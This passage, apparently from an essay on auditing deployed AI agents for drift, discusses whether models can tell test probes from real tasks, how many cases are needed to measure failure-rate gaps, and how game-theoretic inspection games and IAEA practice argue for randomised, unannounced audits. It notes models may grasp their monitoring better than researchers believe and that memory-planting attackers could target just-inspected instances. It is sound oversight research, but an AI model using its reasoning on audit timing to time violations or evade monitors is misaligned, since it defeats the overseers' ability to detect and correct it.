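A realistic simulation does not help if the task itself is suspicious. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the simulation is. Auditors looking for drift often have an easier job because they can use ordinary tasks. For example, they can send the office assistant an invoice from the supplier whose invoices it no longer checks.

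An auditor who has to use probes can estimate the probes' bias by comparing failure rates on them with failure rates on matching real interactions, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the true rates are near 50%, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 535 cases of each kind, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real difference. Comparing rates of rare failures would take many more cases.

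### Inspecting an opponent

A party that wants to avoid inspection may also exploit the timing of inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, define an *inspection game* as a model of an inspector with limited resources who checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to rules it may want to break. The study of these games grew out of arms control in the 1960s. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat them as an extension of statistical testing. The inspectee chooses its actions with the inspector's methods in mind, whereas an ordinary test looks for something that is either present or absent.

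*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes and extends an early version of the inspection game that the mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed in 1962. Suppose an auditor can inspect once in two months. The inspectee will break the rules at most once and can see whether the auditor has already inspected. An inspection catches any violation in the same month. The auditor scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none.

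| Auditor's choice in month 1 | Inspectee behaves in month 1 | Inspectee breaks the rules in month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1 | +1 |
| Save the inspection | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the auditor has no inspection left, so the inspectee can safely break the rules in month 2. The entry below it is 0 because the auditor is then certain to inspect in month 2, so the inspectee follows the rules.

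Let *p* be the probability that the auditor inspects in month 1. If the inspectee breaks the rules at once, the auditor's average score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If the inspectee waits, the average score is −*p*. The auditor does best by making the two equal, which gives *p* = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. Against an inspectee who knew the auditor's strategy, an auditor who always inspected in month 1 would score −1, and one who decided by coin toss would average −1/2.

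With *m* inspections left for *n* months, the probability of inspecting in the current month is

*p* = *S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *S*(*n*, *m*),

where *S*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(*n*, 0) to C(*n*, *m*). For three inspections in twelve months this is 67/299, or 22%. Von Stengel proves that, within the model, this probability doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how much it gains from each. The auditor doesn't need to know whether an earlier violation went unnoticed, either. An auditor who can credibly commit to such a random schedule does better still, because the inspectee then behaves for as long as any inspections remain.

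Nuclear safeguards apply this idea. They aim to deter violations "by the risk of early detection", according to Avenhaus and Krieger. The IAEA normally gives a day to a week's notice of a routine inspection, depending on the material, but may carry out some inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends operating data to an electronic mailbox almost as events happen, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. Similarly, an AI auditor can draw the sample only after instances' records have been stored where nobody can alter them.

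The IAEA also inspects linked facilities at the same time, so that operators cannot move material between them and have it counted twice. If instances exchange notes, an auditor could similarly freeze the whole group's memories at once.

### Whether drift is strategic

One objection is that most drift, like the office assistant's, involves no strategy, so planning audits against an opponent exaggerates how hard drift is to find and may divert money from plain random sampling. Avenhaus and Krieger themselves distinguish inspection games, which involve an adversary, from quality control, where faults are accidents.

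The objection is probably right about most drifted instances, but the auditor can't know beforehand which ones it applies to. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may understand how they are tested and monitored better than researchers believe. People may also try to evade audits. Someone who plants notes in agents' memories would prefer to target instances that the auditor has just inspected, and a customer who misuses its instances has a reason to learn the audit schedule.

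Unpredictable inspection dates protect against strategic violations and delay detection only slightly. In the example with three inspections in twelve months, the auditor's average score is −0.50 when someone with no strategy commits a violation in a random month. A strategic opponent lowers this only to −0.55 if the auditor follows the formula for *p*, but to −1 if the inspection dates are fixed and known. For lasting drift, moving a monthly inspection from a fixed date to a random date in each month increases the average delay from about 15 days to 17.5.

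Probes that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work take much more effort to build than ones it can recognise. Since the measured effects of recognising a probe on a model's behaviour range from negligible to large, an auditor could reserve the harder-to-build probes for instances that can do serious damage and rely on records of past work for the rest.
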